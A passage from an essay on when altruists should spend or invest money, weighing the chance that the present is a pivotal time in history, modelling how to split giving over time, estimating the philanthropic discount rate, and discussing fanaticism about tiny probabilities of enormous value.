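R measures only money, but the people who receive it may also know better how to use it. In MacAskill's example, a donor has a 60% chance of spending well and a successor has an 80% chance, so each later pound is worth a third more than a pound today. If the hinge is 30 years away and the yearly chance of loss is 2%, this raises the break-even credence from 70% to 76%. The difference could be much greater over longer periods. Trammell agrees with MacAskill that later people will probably know better how to use money. The introduction to his interview on patient philanthropy with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) gives the example of a donor two centuries ago, who could not have known to pay for anti-malarial bed nets because nobody knew about germs.

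MacAskill argues that knowledge has improved greatly even since 1970. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics, the study of how to value the creation of new lives, became a serious subject only after Parfit's 1984 book. He adds that nobody knows how large a disaster would have to be to kill everyone, or how likely civilisation would be to recover from a smaller one. There is also still no good theory of how to value tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which someone with a very low credence would want before accepting the wager.

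MacAskill thinks the money should not stay invested for ever, even if there is always more to learn. Learning must slow down eventually, and each generation that waits has less of the future left to influence, so the losses from waiting will at some point outweigh the gains.

It is hard to have both the learning and the low rate of loss. Successors can act on what they learn only if they are free to change the fund's aims, and that freedom also lets them change the aims for the worse. A strict charter may prevent this, but it also preserves the founder's errors. Cecil Rhodes's will, for example, restricted his scholarships to men, and Franklin's rules about tradesmen left Boston with a fund that hardly anyone could use. A patient donor should therefore be wary of combining an R based on a strict charter with gains in knowledge that depend on a loose one.

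A defender of urgent action can add that people learn partly by doing the work. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation with his colleague Tom Davidson, MacAskill worries that learning to spend large sums well may require real-world experience that nobody can speed up. If so, a foundation that has made no grants for a century might be very rich but still unready for the pivotal period. Good opportunities can also disappear because other donors take them or circumstances change. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* suggests that, for some causes, opportunities could improve by about 10% a year or disappear at about the same rate. Improvement at that rate would considerably strengthen the case for waiting, while disappearance at that rate would more than cancel a 5% return.

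### If every generation accepted the wager

If every generation reasoned as OscarD does, none would save, and the people living through the pivotal period would have only their own resources.

Suppose there are ten generations with one unit each, exactly one of them lives at the hinge, and each thinks it has a 10% chance of being that one. If they all accept the wager, one unit goes to the hinge. If they all save until the hinge arrives, and the savings neither grow nor shrink, between one and ten units go to it, or 5.5 on average. If the generation at the hinge fails to recognise it, that generation keeps saving and the whole fund is useless. Saving is still the better policy if the chance of recognising the hinge is above 1/5.5, or about 18%. If half the fund disappears between generations, the average falls to 1.8 units and the chance has to be above 56%.

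Whether to wait for a signal before spending depends on how clear the signal will be and how safely the money can be saved until then. A severe crisis is not enough to justify spending. When interviewers asked Trammell whether patient philanthropists should start spending when COVID-19 appeared, he thought probably not. Most of the damage would occur within a few years, so governments and impatient donors were already willing to pay. He would wait for a crisis with unusually long-lasting effects, or until patient donors were rich enough to do more about a crisis like COVID-19. This test is reasonable but hard to apply in time. By the time it is clear whether a new pathogen will kill millions or end human history, it may be too late to train the researchers who could have stopped it.

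Some signals come early. MacAskill notes that Alan Turing and other computing pioneers identified possible risks from artificial intelligence when people could do little about them. A saver who heard that warning would have had decades to prepare, but would also have had to decide each year whether it was time to spend.

A defender of the wager may object that the ten generations are too much alike. A donor in 1600 had no evidence that people would soon be able to destroy or permanently shape civilisation, and donors today have some. Under the wager, people should spend only if their credence is above the break-even point, so not every generation has to spend. This is a good reply if people judge their own times well. But people can find their own time exceptional without much evidence, as Li Si's "one moment in 10,000 ages" suggests, and a break-even credence of 1% is easy to exceed by mistake.

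The altruist controls only her own money and can't make other generations save, but this does not favour spending, because if nobody else saves, hers may be the only fund available at the hinge. Trammell's *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) reaches a related result for donors who care about the distant future and share a cause with others who do not. Such a donor often does best to invest everything until she is rich enough to influence when the others spend, and the relative gain from doing so grows as her share of the money shrinks.

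Few people would apply either policy to all the money. 80,000 Hours reports in *The emerging school of patient longtermism* that everyone who takes patience seriously still wants to spend something now on the most pressing problems. Direct work also attracts people to the cause, so some of it may serve as investment.

### Harms of acting in haste

A donor who acts instead of saving may be unable to undo what she did if she later changes her mind. MacAskill warns that if people today are wrong enough about morality, even their best-intentioned efforts could do harm. The danger is greatest for those who expect a lock-in, because someone who thinks values are about to become permanent has a reason to establish her own quickly, including any that are mistaken.

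The defender can correctly reply that if a mistake could permanently damage the future, the present was pivotal after all, and acting urgently was not a false alarm. The harm still counts, but in the left-hand column of the table of losses, where it reduces A. In the example with chances of 60% and 80%, MacAskill supposes that a wrong decision is worth nothing. If a wrong decision instead does as much harm as a right one does good, the donor's expected value today is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and her successor's is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so a later pound is worth three times as much as a pound now. An altruist who expects only a twentieth of her money to reach the later hinge would then have a break-even credence of 13% instead of 5%.

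A false alarm can also damage credibility that campaigners will need later. If they persuade a government to prepare for a disaster that does not come, ministers may be slower to listen next time, even if the preparations were sensible. A householder who insures her house against fire avoids this problem because she never claims that it will burn down. Altruists can likewise say that the chance of disaster is 1% and explain why that is enough to justify acting, but it is tempting to overstate the chance. MacAskill, who would like much stronger action on extinction risk, admits that people who share his aims may overstate the danger without meaning to, because the exaggeration would have good effects.

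Spending a lot quickly can also damage the field a donor wants to help. Forethought mentions the risk of attracting grifters, and of distorting the field even when nobody is dishonest. For example, if one donor suddenly pays for most of the research on engineered pandemics, researchers may choose the questions she likes and keep quiet about her mistakes. Slower funding would give researchers time to find out which projects worked.

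Finally, people who act as if the present is pivotal may come to believe that it is. The wager doesn't justify this belief, since it was supposed to work at a low credence. But an organisation that exists to do urgent work will tend to hire people who find it urgent, and they will read a lot about present dangers and very little about those of the twenty-third century. Their credence could rise from 1% to 30% without any new evidence. They would then spend reserves that they should have kept under the original argument, and later arguments for urgency would start from the inflated figure.

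If the belief spreads to the public, it might even weaken support for prevention. In the economic model of *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a higher risk of extinction makes people less willing to invest for the long term, including in preventing extinction, because there may be nobody left to benefit. Real voters may respond differently, since fear of a disaster can also make them demand protection from it. Altruists have more control over their own beliefs than over the public's. They can write down how likely they think it is that the present is pivotal before they start the urgent work, and later ask someone who does not depend on that work whether anything they have learned since justifies a higher estimate.

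## Dividing resources between now and later

So far the altruist has had to spend everything on urgent work or save it all. One of those options is best if returns are constant, because the best use for her first pound is then also the best use for her last. In practice, the first million pounds for pandemic research will go to the most promising projects and the fiftieth million to much weaker ones. Well before she has spent everything, the next pound may do more good in the savings fund. She should then divide the money, and the split depends partly on her credence that the present is pivotal. Even a low credence can make a difference without passing a threshold, so the wager supports spending somewhat more now.

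### When every doubling does equal good

Suppose every doubling of spending does the same amount of good, so that going from £1 million to £2 million achieves as much as going from £100 million to £200 million. The good done then rises with the logarithm of the amount spent, written ln. Suppose also that there is exactly one pivotal time, either now or at a known later date. The altruist spends a share x of her money now, and the rest grows by a factor g before the later date. Let k be the stakes now relative to later, so that k = 9 means a doubling of spending would do nine times as much good at a pivotal time now as at a later one. If p is her credence that the present is pivotal, the expected good is

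p·k·ln(x) + (1 − p)·ln(g(1 − x)).

Moving a little money from savings to present spending gains pk/x for each unit moved and loses (1 − p)/(1 − x). At the best split these are equal, which gives

x = pk / (pk + 1 − p).

An altruist with a credence of 10% should therefore spend 10% now if the stakes are equal, and 50% if k is 9. With a credence of 1%, she should spend about 8% if k is 9, 50% if it is 99, and 91% if it is 999. With constant returns and no growth, the same 1% credence would lead her to spend nothing if k was below 99 and everything if it was above.

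The growth factor g drops out because ln(g(1 − x)) equals ln(g) + ln(1 − x), and her choice of x does not affect ln(g). In the logarithmic case, the split is therefore the same whether her savings triple or grow 17,000-fold, whereas growth and loss largely determined it when returns were constant.

A rough split is also much better than none. If the right share to spend now is 10% and she spends 1%, the mistake is as bad as losing 13% of her money at the start. Spending 50% is as bad as losing 31%. Under the formula, spending nothing now would be infinitely bad because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. That is a flaw in the assumption, because other people will spend something at both times. If they already spend enough at one of them, her best share for that time can be zero.

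### Faster and slower diminishing returns

Returns may diminish faster or slower than this. Economists often describe the speed with a number η, the curvature. If someone has already spent an amount c, the good done by the next pound is proportional to 1/c^η. Returns are constant if η is 0 and logarithmic if it is 1. If it is 2, doubling the amount already spent cuts the value of the next pound to a quarter. The best split is then

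x/(1 − x) = [pk/(1 − p)]^(1/η) · g^((η−1)/η).

The table shows the share to spend now for a credence of 10% and equal stakes. The growth factors, 2.4 over 30 years and 304 over 200 years, are the averages given earlier for a fund with a 2% yearly chance of loss. For now, we assume the altruist is certain to get this growth.

| Curvature | Savings keep their value (g = 1) | g = 2.4 | g = 304 |
|---|---|---|---|
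| η = 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.004% |
| η = 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| η = 2 | 25% | 34% | 85% |

More growth is a reason to save if η is below 1 and a reason to spend if it is above 1. Growth turns each pound she saves into more pounds later, but it also makes the later fund larger, so the last pound in it does less good. If savings grow tenfold and η is 1, each later pound does a tenth as much good, so the two effects cancel. If η is 2, each later pound does a hundredth as much good, so ten of them do only a tenth as much as one would have without the growth, and she can provide well for the later date with a small part of her money. If η is 0.5, each later pound does about 32% as much good, so ten of them do about three times as much as one would have without the growth, and she should save more.

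A patient donor therefore can't rely on high returns alone. She also needs to know how quickly good projects run out. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a post about giving to the global poor, notes in its discussion that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy uses a logarithmic curve and that the charity evaluator GiveWell sometimes uses an η of 1.59. Both describe how much extra income is worth to a household, so they are little guide to how quickly further grants for pandemic research become less useful.

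The same post illustrates why diminishing returns do not require every donor to split her money. In its model, extra income is worth less to people as they get richer, but a single donation is too small to change their income much. The returns on one donor's money are therefore nearly constant, and she should save all of it as long as investments grow faster than the recipients' incomes. The post puts these rates at about 5.2% and 2.6% a year.

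The same is true of a small donor to pandemic research. The share x applies to all the money that people with her aims control, so she should use her money to move the total towards the best split. If they have £100 million and should spend £10 million now, but have committed only £4 million, she should give her £1,000 now. If they have committed £20 million, she should save it. *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* defines patient philanthropy relative to current spending, as the view that the community is spending too fast and should save more at the margin. A donor who thinks the community should spend half its money now would therefore count as patient if it was on course to spend 80%.

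### Spending year by year

Trammell's model of philanthropic timing, in which influentialness is the scale factor for each period, replaces the two dates with spending that can continue indefinitely. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, begins with a simple case in which the scale factor never changes, apart from a discount on later good. A funder earns interest at a rate r and discounts the good done later at a rate δ per year. If nobody else pays for the same work, she should spend a constant fraction of her remaining fund each year:

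(rη − r + δ) / η.

If η is 1, this fraction is δ, and the interest rate drops out as g did. With interest of 5% and a discount rate of 0.5%, she should spend 0.5% of the fund a year if η is 1, or 2.75% if η is 2. If η is 0.5, the formula gives minus 4%, which means no plan is best. However slowly she spends, spending more slowly would be better, but never spending would be the worst plan.

The discount rate can include pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit just because it comes later. Many altruists reject this. Trammell cites a survey of donors in the effective altruism movement in which 44% of 377 respondents reported no pure time preference and 10% reported a rate of at least 5% a year. Most investors have some, and a patient donor can profit from their impatience. In an example from *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (RPTP stands for "rate of pure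 time preference"), investments return 7% a year and investors discount their own future welfare at 2%. The cost of improving someone's welfare then rises by only 5% a year, so a donor without the investors' impatience can do about 2% more good by waiting a year.

In his 2020 paper, Trammell lets the cost of doing good, the interest rate and the discount rate all change over time. He concludes that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. Each pound does more when good work is cheaper, but if η is 1, this doesn't justify moving money to the cheaper period, for the same reason that growth in savings doesn't. A donor should put more into a period if its results matter more, as they would at a pivotal time.

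### Sharing a cause with less patient funders

Most donors support causes that others also fund. In Trammell's later paper, two funders support the same work and differ only in how much they discount the future. Even if the difference is slight, the simplest outcome is that the less patient funder pays for everything at first and the more patient one pays for everything afterwards. The less patient funder also gains from moving first, because she can spend faster than she otherwise would, knowing that the other will take over when her money runs out.

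Suppose a patient funder with a discount rate of 0.5% and a less patient one with a rate of 2% have equal funds and logarithmic returns. If they had to commit to their plans at the same time, Trammell's formulas imply that the patient funder would start spending after about 80 years. If the less patient funder can exploit her position, the patient one has to start after about 53 years. Trammell also finds that as a patient funder's share of the total shrinks towards zero, a legal minimum on yearly spending, which forces early spending, becomes almost as bad for that funder as confiscation.

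Equally patient donors can end up in much the same position if they disagree about whether the present is pivotal. For example, two donors might each have £1 million, with logarithmic returns and equal stakes at both dates. The first thinks there is a 50% chance that the present is pivotal and wants half of their combined £2 million spent now. The second puts the chance at 10% and wants a tenth spent now. If the first spends her whole million now, the second should save all of hers, even though she would spend 10% of it now if she were alone. If the second spent £100,000 now anyway, the first could save £100,000 of her own to restore the split she wanted.

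An altruist could easily use this as an excuse to leave urgent work to others. Before she saves all her money, she should check that other people are paying for the projects she has in mind. General spending on pandemics, for example, may not include research on those that could end human history. Trammell's example also contains no hinge, and a patient funder who waited 53 years would have nothing in place for a hinge that came in 30 years.

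The Patient Philanthropy Fund is an attempt to put patience into practice. It started with about $1 million from donors including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and aimed to raise $100 million (Inside Philanthropy, 2021). Trammell, who sat on its management committee, expected it to do the most good if there was a "really sharp spike in need" or a fall in other funding. A pivotal time would be a spike in need, and the fall in funding follows from his model, where it happens once less patient donors have run out of money.

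### Estimating the philanthropic discount rate

Someone with no pure time preference still has reasons to discount the future, because her fund may fail or humanity may die out before anyone can use the money. In his 2020 essay *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, Michael Dickens roughly estimated the yearly chance of each such event for an institution.

| Reason to discount | Yearly rate |
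|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.001% to 0.2% |
| Advanced AI makes money useless | 0.001% to 3% |
| Economic collapse | No estimate |
| Expropriation | 0% to 0.05% |
| The institution changes its purpose | 0.5% |
| Opportunities get worse or better | −10% to 10% |

Leaving out the last row, he put the total at 0.5% to 2.3%, but the upper figures in the table add up to 3.75%. The difference seems to come from AI. The surveys of researchers he used implied at most 1.78% a year, while the 3% came from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users then expected general AI by about 2043. The AI row covers good outcomes as well as bad ones, because a philanthropist's money would be useless if everyone already had all they needed. Anyone who thinks there is a 50% chance that one or the other will happen within ten years would need a rate of about 6.7% for AI alone.

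With logarithmic returns, the discount rate is also the fraction of the fund to spend each year. At a discount rate of 0.5% a year, a donor would commit about 14% of her present wealth to spending over the next 30 years. At 2.3% she would commit half, and at 3.75% about two-thirds. Even a completely patient donor may therefore have good reason to spend a lot in the next few decades, just because her savings may be useless later.

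The 0.5% rate for changes of purpose relies on Trammell's quick look at old institutions. A reader commenting on the essay objected that many of these institutions survived only by changing their values, such as the Catholic Church, which promotes quite different things now than it did in the eleventh century. A donor who wants her money to keep serving the same ends should probably use a higher rate.

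The range in the last row is wide enough to outweigh the others. Dickens's best evidence on whether opportunities improve is GiveWell's estimates for its most cost-effective charity. The cost of doing as much good as saving a life fell from $3,463 in 2013 to $443 in 2019, adjusted for inflation. Some of the drop came from cheaper deworming and some from changes in the estimates, but forecasters on Metaculus expected little further progress by 2031. Dickens guessed that a funder concerned with global poverty should discount at 0.5% to 1% overall. For more neglected causes, he thought learning might be so rapid that the rate was negative, in which case a funder should wait to spend until learning slowed.

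He also argued that the long-run rate should be lower, perhaps 0.5%. A 0.2% yearly chance of extinction cannot last long if humanity is to have a long future, since it would leave only a one-in-500-million chance of surviving 10,000 years. A falling discount rate is a reason to spend faster at first, but how much faster depends on the model. In one of his examples, the best spending rate is 0.11% today and 0.10% in the long run, while in a version of Trammell's model the funder should spend at today's discount rate.

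Dickens later tried a different method in *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate*. He started from the rate at which ordinary people discount the future and adjusted it for the reasons for discounting that philanthropists do not share. This avoids guessing the chance of every disaster separately, but its accuracy depends on the estimate of how philanthropists differ from everyone else. In *Should patient philanthropists invest differently*, he concluded that a low discount rate should make almost no difference to which investments a donor holds.

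### What the two-period formula leaves out

The formula for x assumes that if the pivotal time is not now, it will certainly come later. Suppose the altruist has a credence of 10% that it is now, 30% that it will come in the next century and 20% that it will come after that, which leaves 40% for no pivotal time. She can ignore the last possibility, because her choice makes no difference in that case. With logarithmic returns and equal stakes, she should divide her money in proportion to the other three credences, so 17% goes to the present, 50% to the next century and 33% to later times. Under the two-period formula, she would give the present only 10%.

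She may also learn whether the present is pivotal in time to act on it. Suppose that if it is, she has an even chance of finding out in time to spend her savings, and that late spending is as useful as early spending. How much she spends at first then matters, in the pivotal case, only if she doesn't find out in time. With a credence of 10% and k = 9, her best initial share falls from 50% to about 33%. If preparation takes years, as it does when training researchers, late spending will be less useful and her best initial share will lie between these two figures.

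The possibility of losing the whole fund can matter even more. The discussion of *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* suggests treating a 1% yearly chance of loss as a lower investment return, such as 4.2% instead of 5.2%. This is a good approximation when returns to spending are constant, because only the average matters, but it fails when they are logarithmic. A fund with a 2% yearly chance of loss has only a 1.8% chance of lasting 200 years, and with logarithmic returns, its enormous size if it survives does little to make up for that risk. If we assign a fixed value to the outcome in which the fund fails, the altruist with a credence of 10% and equal stakes should spend 86% now, compared with 10% when growth was certain. With a credence of 1%, she should spend 36% now.

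In the standard model that value is minus infinity, because the fund has nothing left to spend. Dickens accepted in his replies to readers that this was unrealistic. He had tried a version in which the worst outcome was zero and got about the same recommended spending, though he called the check very preliminary.

A large group of donors can avoid much of this problem by dividing its savings among many trustees. If the trustees fail independently, the group will lose most of its money but probably not all of it, and the losses act like a lower rate of growth. This moves the best share to spend now back towards 10%. The group would need a great many trustees, since even with a hundred there is a 17% chance that none will last 200 years. The trustees would also have to be independent, and one reader pointed out to Dickens that a whole movement could collapse or change its aims at once.

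OscarD suggested using Trammell's model as the basis for the simulations he wanted. These would add less than one might expect if returns are logarithmic and the plan is fixed in advance. Growth then doesn't affect how an altruist should divide her resources, so she needs only the average stakes at each date, which she can work out from her credences. Simulations would be more useful if returns diminish at another rate or if she can change her plan as she learns.

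Nobody seems to have published the general model OscarD describes, although there are models fitted to AI risk in particular. In *Research and Movement Building for Utility Maximizers*, Sempere (2020) models a movement that can spend or save, and can also fund research to make later grants more effective or recruit new donors. *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies* models an individual donor with uncertain investments, and finds that the best plan almost always concentrates giving in certain years, but that giving a constant amount may lose relatively little value, depending on the discount rate. A model for OscarD's purpose would also need to include the chance that a pivotal time comes in any given decade and the chance that donors recognise it.

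## Tiny probabilities and fanaticism

If missing a pivotal time is bad enough compared with a false alarm, the break-even credence falls almost to zero. An altruist who accepts the wager at a credence of 10% or 1% reasons like someone buying home insurance. But at one in a million trillion, which MacAskill compares to the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row, she would be giving up a certain benefit to act on a claim that is almost certainly false.

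### What fanaticism is

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) describes a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. It seems at least permissible to save the thousand, and Greaves and MacAskill regard this worry as one of the most plausible ways their argument for longtermism might fail.

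Fanaticism is the view that for any sure good, however large, a tiny chance of a large enough good is better. More exactly, for every finite value v and every probability p above zero, there is a finite value V such that a chance p of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Anyone who ranks options by expected value and sets no upper limit on value has to accept this, because the gamble's expected value is p × V, which is more than v whenever V is more than v/p. If v is a thousand lives and p is 10^-18, any V above 10^21 lives is enough.

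A person can accept the wager at a credence of 1% without being a fanatic, because she might stop following expected value when probabilities fall below one in a billion. Fanaticism is also different from demandingness. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post about the 2025 volume *Essays on Longtermism*, points out that a theory can require arbitrarily large sacrifices without being fanatical, as long as it requires them only when the payoff is likely. Someone who gave away nearly all her income to stop a pandemic that was probably coming would be making a great sacrifice without relying on a tiny probability.

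Philosophers call a choice Pascalian if a tiny chance of a vast payoff decides it, after Blaise Pascal, who argued that any chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to live as a believer. Whether the altruist's choice is Pascalian depends both on how likely she thinks it is that the present is pivotal and on how much difference her grant would make if it is. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the present is pivotal and that, if it is, her grant would raise the chance of a good future by one in 100 million. The chance that her grant makes the difference is then one in a billion. Unlike the householder's insurance, which pays out whenever there is a fire, her grant would probably achieve nothing even if the present is pivotal.

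### How low the credence is

MacAskill puts the chance of being among the million most influential people at one in a million trillion (10^-18), assuming a future population of a trillion trillion, which is possible if people settle just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way. For a future of only a hundred trillion people, he puts it at one in a hundred million (10^-8), about the chance of winning the lottery.

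Both figures are priors, the probabilities someone should assign before looking at the evidence. Her decision should depend on her credence after looking at it, which can be very different. The prior chance that a shuffled pack of cards is in any particular order is about one in 10^68, yet a person who sees the cards dealt face up can be fairly sure of their order. MacAskill accepts this, but he finds the hinge hypothesis "fishy" as well as unlikely. The hypothesis is more like seeing the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, which should make you doubt that anyone shuffled them. Someone who seems to be living at the hinge of history should likewise suspect a mistake in her reasoning.

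He measures the evidence she would need with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Raising a credence from 10^-8 to 10% takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that barely reaches statistical significance provides a factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. The wager may need a credence of only 1%. Reaching 1% from 10^-8 would take three independent pieces of evidence with a factor of 100 each, and reaching it from 10^-18 would take eight.

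The date at which we live may be very strong evidence that our time is pivotal, and most of the argument for this comes from MacAskill. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. If it grew by even 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would end up producing 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so the period of fast growth must be short. MacAskill says that anyone who thinks it 10% likely that the most influential time falls in a period of such growth should think it at least 10% likely that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. If exactly one century is pivotal, and this 10% is spread evenly over a hundred centuries, the probability that it is ours is 0.1%.

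This 0.1% estimate is far above 10^-18. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because a pivotal century would contain about ten billion people rather than a million, but adjusting for this only raises the prior to 10^-14. MacAskill objects that fast growth gives us no reason to pick our own century over others in the next few millennia. He is right, which is why the estimate is no higher than 0.1%. To get near 10^-18, the altruist would have to be almost certain that our early place in history is no evidence that our century is pivotal. She would also have to answer Chappell's point that the argument for a tiny probability may itself be flawed.

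If she stays with the prior, a larger future doesn't strengthen the wager. With N people to come, her prior is a million divided by N. If the stakes are proportional to N, their product with the prior is a million whatever N is. For example, 10^-18 × 10^24 and 10^-8 × 10^14 both equal 10^6. Evidence with a fixed Bayes factor multiplies both products equally, so they stay equal. But the 0.1% in the last calculation came from the date alone and doesn't fall as N rises. For someone who accepts that figure, a future ten billion times as large multiplies the expected loss from an extinction she could have prevented by ten billion.

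### The case for accepting it

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that people who reject fanaticism have to accept something worse. One of its arguments uses a series of trades, each with a slightly lower chance of a much larger benefit. Suppose the altruist can save a thousand people for certain, but could instead take a 99% chance of saving ten thousand. She would surely accept this trade, and should then also accept a 98.01% chance of saving a hundred thousand. Each trade leaves her with 99% of her previous chance and multiplies the number of people by ten.

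| Swaps | Chance of success | People saved if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10^3 |
| 100 | 37% | 10^103 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 10^1,003 |
| 4,124 | 1 in 10^18 | 10^4,127 |

If every swap is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, then the last row is better than the first. She has given up a thousand certain rescues for a chance of one in a million trillion.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory about such choices has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends going all the way down the table, however good the sure thing is. A timid theory allows her to stop somewhere, passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory allows A to beat B, and B to beat C, without A beating C, so it can recommend every swap but not the whole series.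 Francis's *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, gives everyday examples. It would be timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark because a lottery ticket might win.

Few people choose to give up transitivity. If the altruist prefers each row to the one before it but prefers the first row to the last, she will pay a small fee to go back from the last to the first. She will then accept all the swaps again and pay another fee, repeating this until she has nothing left.

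Timidity is more tempting, but a timid person has to start refusing swaps at some particular point. She might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving some number of people but refuse a chance 1% smaller, no matter how many people it could save. The difference could be far smaller than 1%. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either judge choices with the same structure inconsistently or give absurd weight to tiny differences in probability.

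The numbers in the table are far larger than any population that could exist, which weakens the argument in practice. The largest future in Greaves and MacAskill's list, a Milky Way full of digital minds, contains 10^45 lives. Getting there from a thousand takes only 42 tenfold steps, so to end up with a chance of 10^-18, she would have to give up about 63% of her remaining chance at each step. The first swap would then replace a thousand certain rescues with a 37% chance of ten thousand, or 3,700 in expectation. A cautious person could reasonably decline that. So someone who was certain that the future had a maximum size could resist the chain without being absurdly timid, though Wilkinson could reply that nobody should be certain of it.

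Another of Wilkinson's arguments is named after an old objection in population ethics, that whether it is good to have a child should not depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Suppose the altruist avoids fanaticism by letting each extra life add slightly less value than the one before. She values a history with n billion good lives at n/(n + 10), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. She can add a billion good lives for certain, or take a 1% chance of adding a trillion. On her scale, the sure billion is better if 80 billion people have already lived good lives, but the gamble is better if 120 billion have. Her preference changes at 100 billion, which is not far from estimates of how many people have ever been born. A new study of the population of ancient Egypt could therefore change what she should do for people who are not yet born, although nothing she does can affect the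 Egyptians.

Other ways of rejecting fanaticism can have a different problem. A person may know that she would prefer the sure option whatever she learned from a study of the past, but still have to prefer the gamble until she has read the study, because her uncertainty about the past makes the gamble better overall. The altruist avoids this problem by maximising expected value on her own scale, but Wilkinson counts the problem against many theories that reject fanaticism. In a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, he defends the Egyptian argument against objections from the philosophers Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

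Fanatics have problems too, the best known of which is the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The altruist saves 2 lives if the first head comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. The expected number of lives saved is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit. But every actual result is finite, so whatever she gets, she will want to exchange it for another game, even if entering means giving up a million more lives. She knows this before the first toss. The complaint about the person who keeps paying to go round in a circle therefore applies to her as well, so an appeal to consistency doesn't clearly favour fanaticism.

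### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The oldest response to the St Petersburg game is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon put the threshold at one in 10,000. He reasoned that this is about the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within the next day, which such a man ignores. A donor who followed Buffon could still accept the wager at a credence of 0.1%, as long as she applied the threshold to her credence and not to the chance that her own gift makes the difference.

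Buffon's threshold is much too high for many ordinary purposes. Airlines run roughly 100,000 flights a day, so ignoring a one-in-20,000 chance of a crash on each could mean five crashes a day. Greaves and MacAskill note that people sensibly wear helmets and seat belts to guard against a one-in-a-million risk of death, which is the risk of cycling 35 miles or driving 500.

The philosopher Bradley Monton sets his own threshold far lower, at about 5 × 10^-16, or one in two quadrillion. This excludes MacAskill's prior of 10^-18 but not his prior of 10^-8. For someone who stays with the prior, the probability equals Monton's threshold if the future contains 2 × 10^21 people. If she expected slightly fewer, she would have to take seriously the possibility that she is among the most influential, but she could ignore that possibility if she then learned that the future could be slightly larger. It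 would be odd if the prospect of more people removed her reason to protect them.

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold is a version of the timid option that specifies where to stop. Under this rule, a large enough number of lives outweighs a certain disaster when the probability is just above the threshold, but no number of lives outweighs even a bruised knee when the probability is slightly lower and falls below it.

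The verdict also depends on how we group the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an engineered pandemic ends human history this century. We can divide this possibility by the minute the pandemic starts and by which of a million places it starts in. Each version then has a chance of about 2 × 10^-16, which is below Monton's threshold. A person who ignored every version would be ignoring the pandemic. A defender of thresholds can avoid this by considering the probability of an outcome at least as bad as a given level, which recombines the versions. But she is still timid when the combined probability is close to the threshold.

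Someone might use expected value for ordinary stakes but set it aside when the stakes become astronomical, reasoning that no formal theory works everywhere. She would still have to choose a cutoff, and two almost identical cases could fall on opposite sides of it.

### Bounded value and background uncertainty

The altruist's scale of n/(n + 10) is bounded, because no future can be worth more than 1. A 10^-18 chance of the best future is therefore worth at most 10^-18, and any sure good worth more than that is better. This rules out fanaticism, but the wager still succeeds at the credences people usually discuss. Suppose her grant would raise the chance of the best possible future by one in 100 million if the present is pivotal, and would lose a trillionth of that future's value if it is not. The break-even credence is then about one in 10,000, so a credence of 0.1% that the present is pivotal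 is enough to justify the grant.

But she has to stop caring about size just where longtermists think it matters most. On her scale, a future with a trillion good lives is worth 0.9901. If she were sure of that future, she would refuse to exchange it for a 99% chance of a future of any size, assuming the remaining 1% was worth nothing. She would refuse even a trillion trillion lives at those odds, though refusing two trillion might be sensible caution. A similar limit on how bad things can be would mean that, once enough people had suffered, the suffering of a billion more would hardly count. Also, no particular limit seems more natural than one ten times as high.

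Christian Tarsney proposes that people need not maximise expected value and must only avoid options that are stochastically dominated. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Considered alone, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion people does not dominate saving a thousand for certain, since it gives a much lower chance of saving anyone. But the total value of the world also depends on many things that an altruist can't affect and is very unsure about, such as how much life there is in distant galaxies.

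This background uncertainty can change the comparison. Saving a thousand people adds a thousand lives to the total whatever the background, which makes the total very slightly more likely to reach any given level. The gamble almost always adds nothing, but occasionally it adds enough to push the total past nearly any level. If the background is uncertain enough, the gamble raises the chance of reaching every level by more than saving the thousand does, so it dominates.

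We can work out when this happens if the probability of a background total falls by the same proportion with each step away from the middle. Let the spread be the distance over which it falls to about 37% of its previous level. The gamble then dominates if its chance of success is above roughly 1,000 divided by the spread. If the spread is 10^12 lives, the chance would have to be about one in a billion, so the altruist may save the thousand. If the spread is 10^16 lives, a chance of about one in ten trillion is enough, and she has to take the gamble.

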